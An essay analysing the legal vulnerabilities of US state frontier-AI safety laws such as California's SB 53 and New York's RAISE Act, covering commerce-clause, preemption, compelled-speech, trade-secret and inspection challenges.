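The Justice Department's main move so far came in April 2026, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against a different kind of law, Colorado's act on discrimination by AI systems. By early December it had apparently not sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act.

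A challenger could argue that the Constitution bars states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so New York's rules affect how it works everywhere. In 2023, the Supreme Court made this argument harder to win by upholding California's ban on the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though almost all the farms were in other states. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike usually survives this kind of challenge. SB 53 treats them alike, and the companies it burdens most are Californian.

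State AI laws could also be challenged through the Federal Communications Commission. In September 2025 it asked whether these laws were preventing companies from providing telecommunications services, which federal law forbids states to do. The December order told the agency to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the agency has no authority over information services such as AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Their case looks strong because a safety framework has little to do with whether a phone company can offer its service.

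Congress could override the state laws much more easily, but it has refused to do so. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of federal preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Rob Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in opposing the attempt, and Congress left the provision out.

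The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections makes a broad federal override of state laws even less likely. Transformer reported that none of the three federal frontier bills would displace stronger state laws. President Trump would still have to sign any compromise, and he might demand that federal incident reports replace state ones. California and New York already let companies follow equivalent federal reporting rules instead.

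### The right not to speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, including speech by companies. Courts are lenient when a law makes a business state plain facts about what it sells, as nutrition labeling rules do. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, such a rule usually stands if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the rule reasonably serves a public interest without being unduly burdensome.

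Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling state interest, which states usually fail to do.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows how a disclosure law can cross this line. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they moderated content. They had to say whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, provide any definitions, and report how often they had acted on such content. California described this as transparency about the companies' own policies. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued.

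A trial judge applied the lenient test and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed in September 2024. It reasoned that the law made a company describe its practices in the state's categories and so take a position on what counts as hate speech or disinformation. The court found that the law probably failed the strict test because California could have pursued transparency with a narrower law. In a February 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

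SB 53 resembles the social media law, which may make it harder for California to defend. Both laws require large technology companies to explain their own policies on subjects that the state selected. A developer that considers AI catastrophe a fantasy must still publish a framework on "catastrophic risk" as the legislature defined it. The developer can say in the framework that it thinks the risk is remote, but the social media law also let a company answer that it did not define hate speech, and that law still failed in court.

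*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided a month before *X Corp.*, may be a closer precedent. It concerned a California children's privacy law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and to plan how to reduce the harm. Businesses had to give these reports to the Attorney General on request but did not have to publish them. The court still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced businesses to give opinions on which content might harm children. California therefore cannot count on confidentiality to defend its requirement that developers send summaries of internal risk to the emergency office.

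California has a good argument that both cases differ from SB 53. They concerned what private people may say or read online, which the First Amendment protects especially strongly, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. Preventing mass deaths is also a more compelling aim than transparency about content moderation. However, some of the danger comes from information that a model gives its users, and a developer could argue that a framework for withholding such information is a policy on speech.

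In 2023 California passed two climate disclosure laws. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53, to publish reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk law while it considered an appeal, but allowed the emissions law to proceed. The court gave no reasons, but its decision is consistent with judges being more worried by compelled risk assessments than by compelled measurements.

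### xAI's challenge and trade secrets

Companies can also object that disclosure destroys the value of a secret. At the end of December 2025, xAI asked a federal court to block AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that its choice of data was valuable because rivals didn't know it, and that forced publication took its property without payment and compelled it to speak.

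In March 2026 the trial judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the required summary would reveal any of them. He also thought the law asked for facts about datasets and not for the company's opinions of them, a distinction that matters for SB 53. His ruling is preliminary and does not bind other courts.

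SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a trade-secret challenge because it lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, which AB 2013 does not expressly allow. But SB 53 is more vulnerable to the argument that it compels opinions, because its framework has to explain how the company judges danger, while AB 2013 requires facts about data sources.

### The duties most at risk

The public explanations of risk that SB 53 requires are therefore the parts of the law most vulnerable to legal challenge, and they are also its core. They include the framework's sections on thresholds and safeguards and the summaries of risk assessments in transparency reports. New York's version may be slightly more vulnerable because it requires more detail, though a Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind the courts there.

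Incident reporting rules are less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A developer must state what happened and when, much as an airline reports a fire. Explaining why the event qualifies may involve some judgment, but the report is mostly factual. Rules requiring the basic items in a transparency report, such as the release date and supported languages, are even less vulnerable. The ban on materially false statements is the least vulnerable of the speech rules, because the First Amendment gives little protection to a business that misleads the public about its products.

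The duty to follow a framework mostly governs conduct, but it would have little effect if a court struck down the duty to write one. Developers could then withdraw their frameworks, and California would again have to rely on its older consumer laws to enforce whatever they chose to publish.

A direct safety rule may be easier to defend against a free-speech claim than a duty to write about the dangers of AI, even though legislators chose disclosure partly because it seemed the mildest form of regulation. Becker's cap on computing power, for example, restricts what a company does and doesn't require it to express any view. The monthly figures that support the cap are numbers, like emissions data. AB 1's resident evaluators raise a separate question, because the Fourth Amendment limits government inspections of business premises. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance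 that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral official before complying. A bill with resident evaluators would probably need to give companies a quick way to contest a demand.

California could reduce the risk by asking for more facts and fewer opinions. A transparency report could list each safety test, its date, the score, the score that would have triggered a safeguard, and how many days outside evaluators had with the model. A court could more easily uphold a requirement to report such facts, and auditors and prosecutors could more easily check them. The facts would also reveal more to competitors, so the state would need to keep letting companies redact their reports and have some way for an official to read the redacted text.
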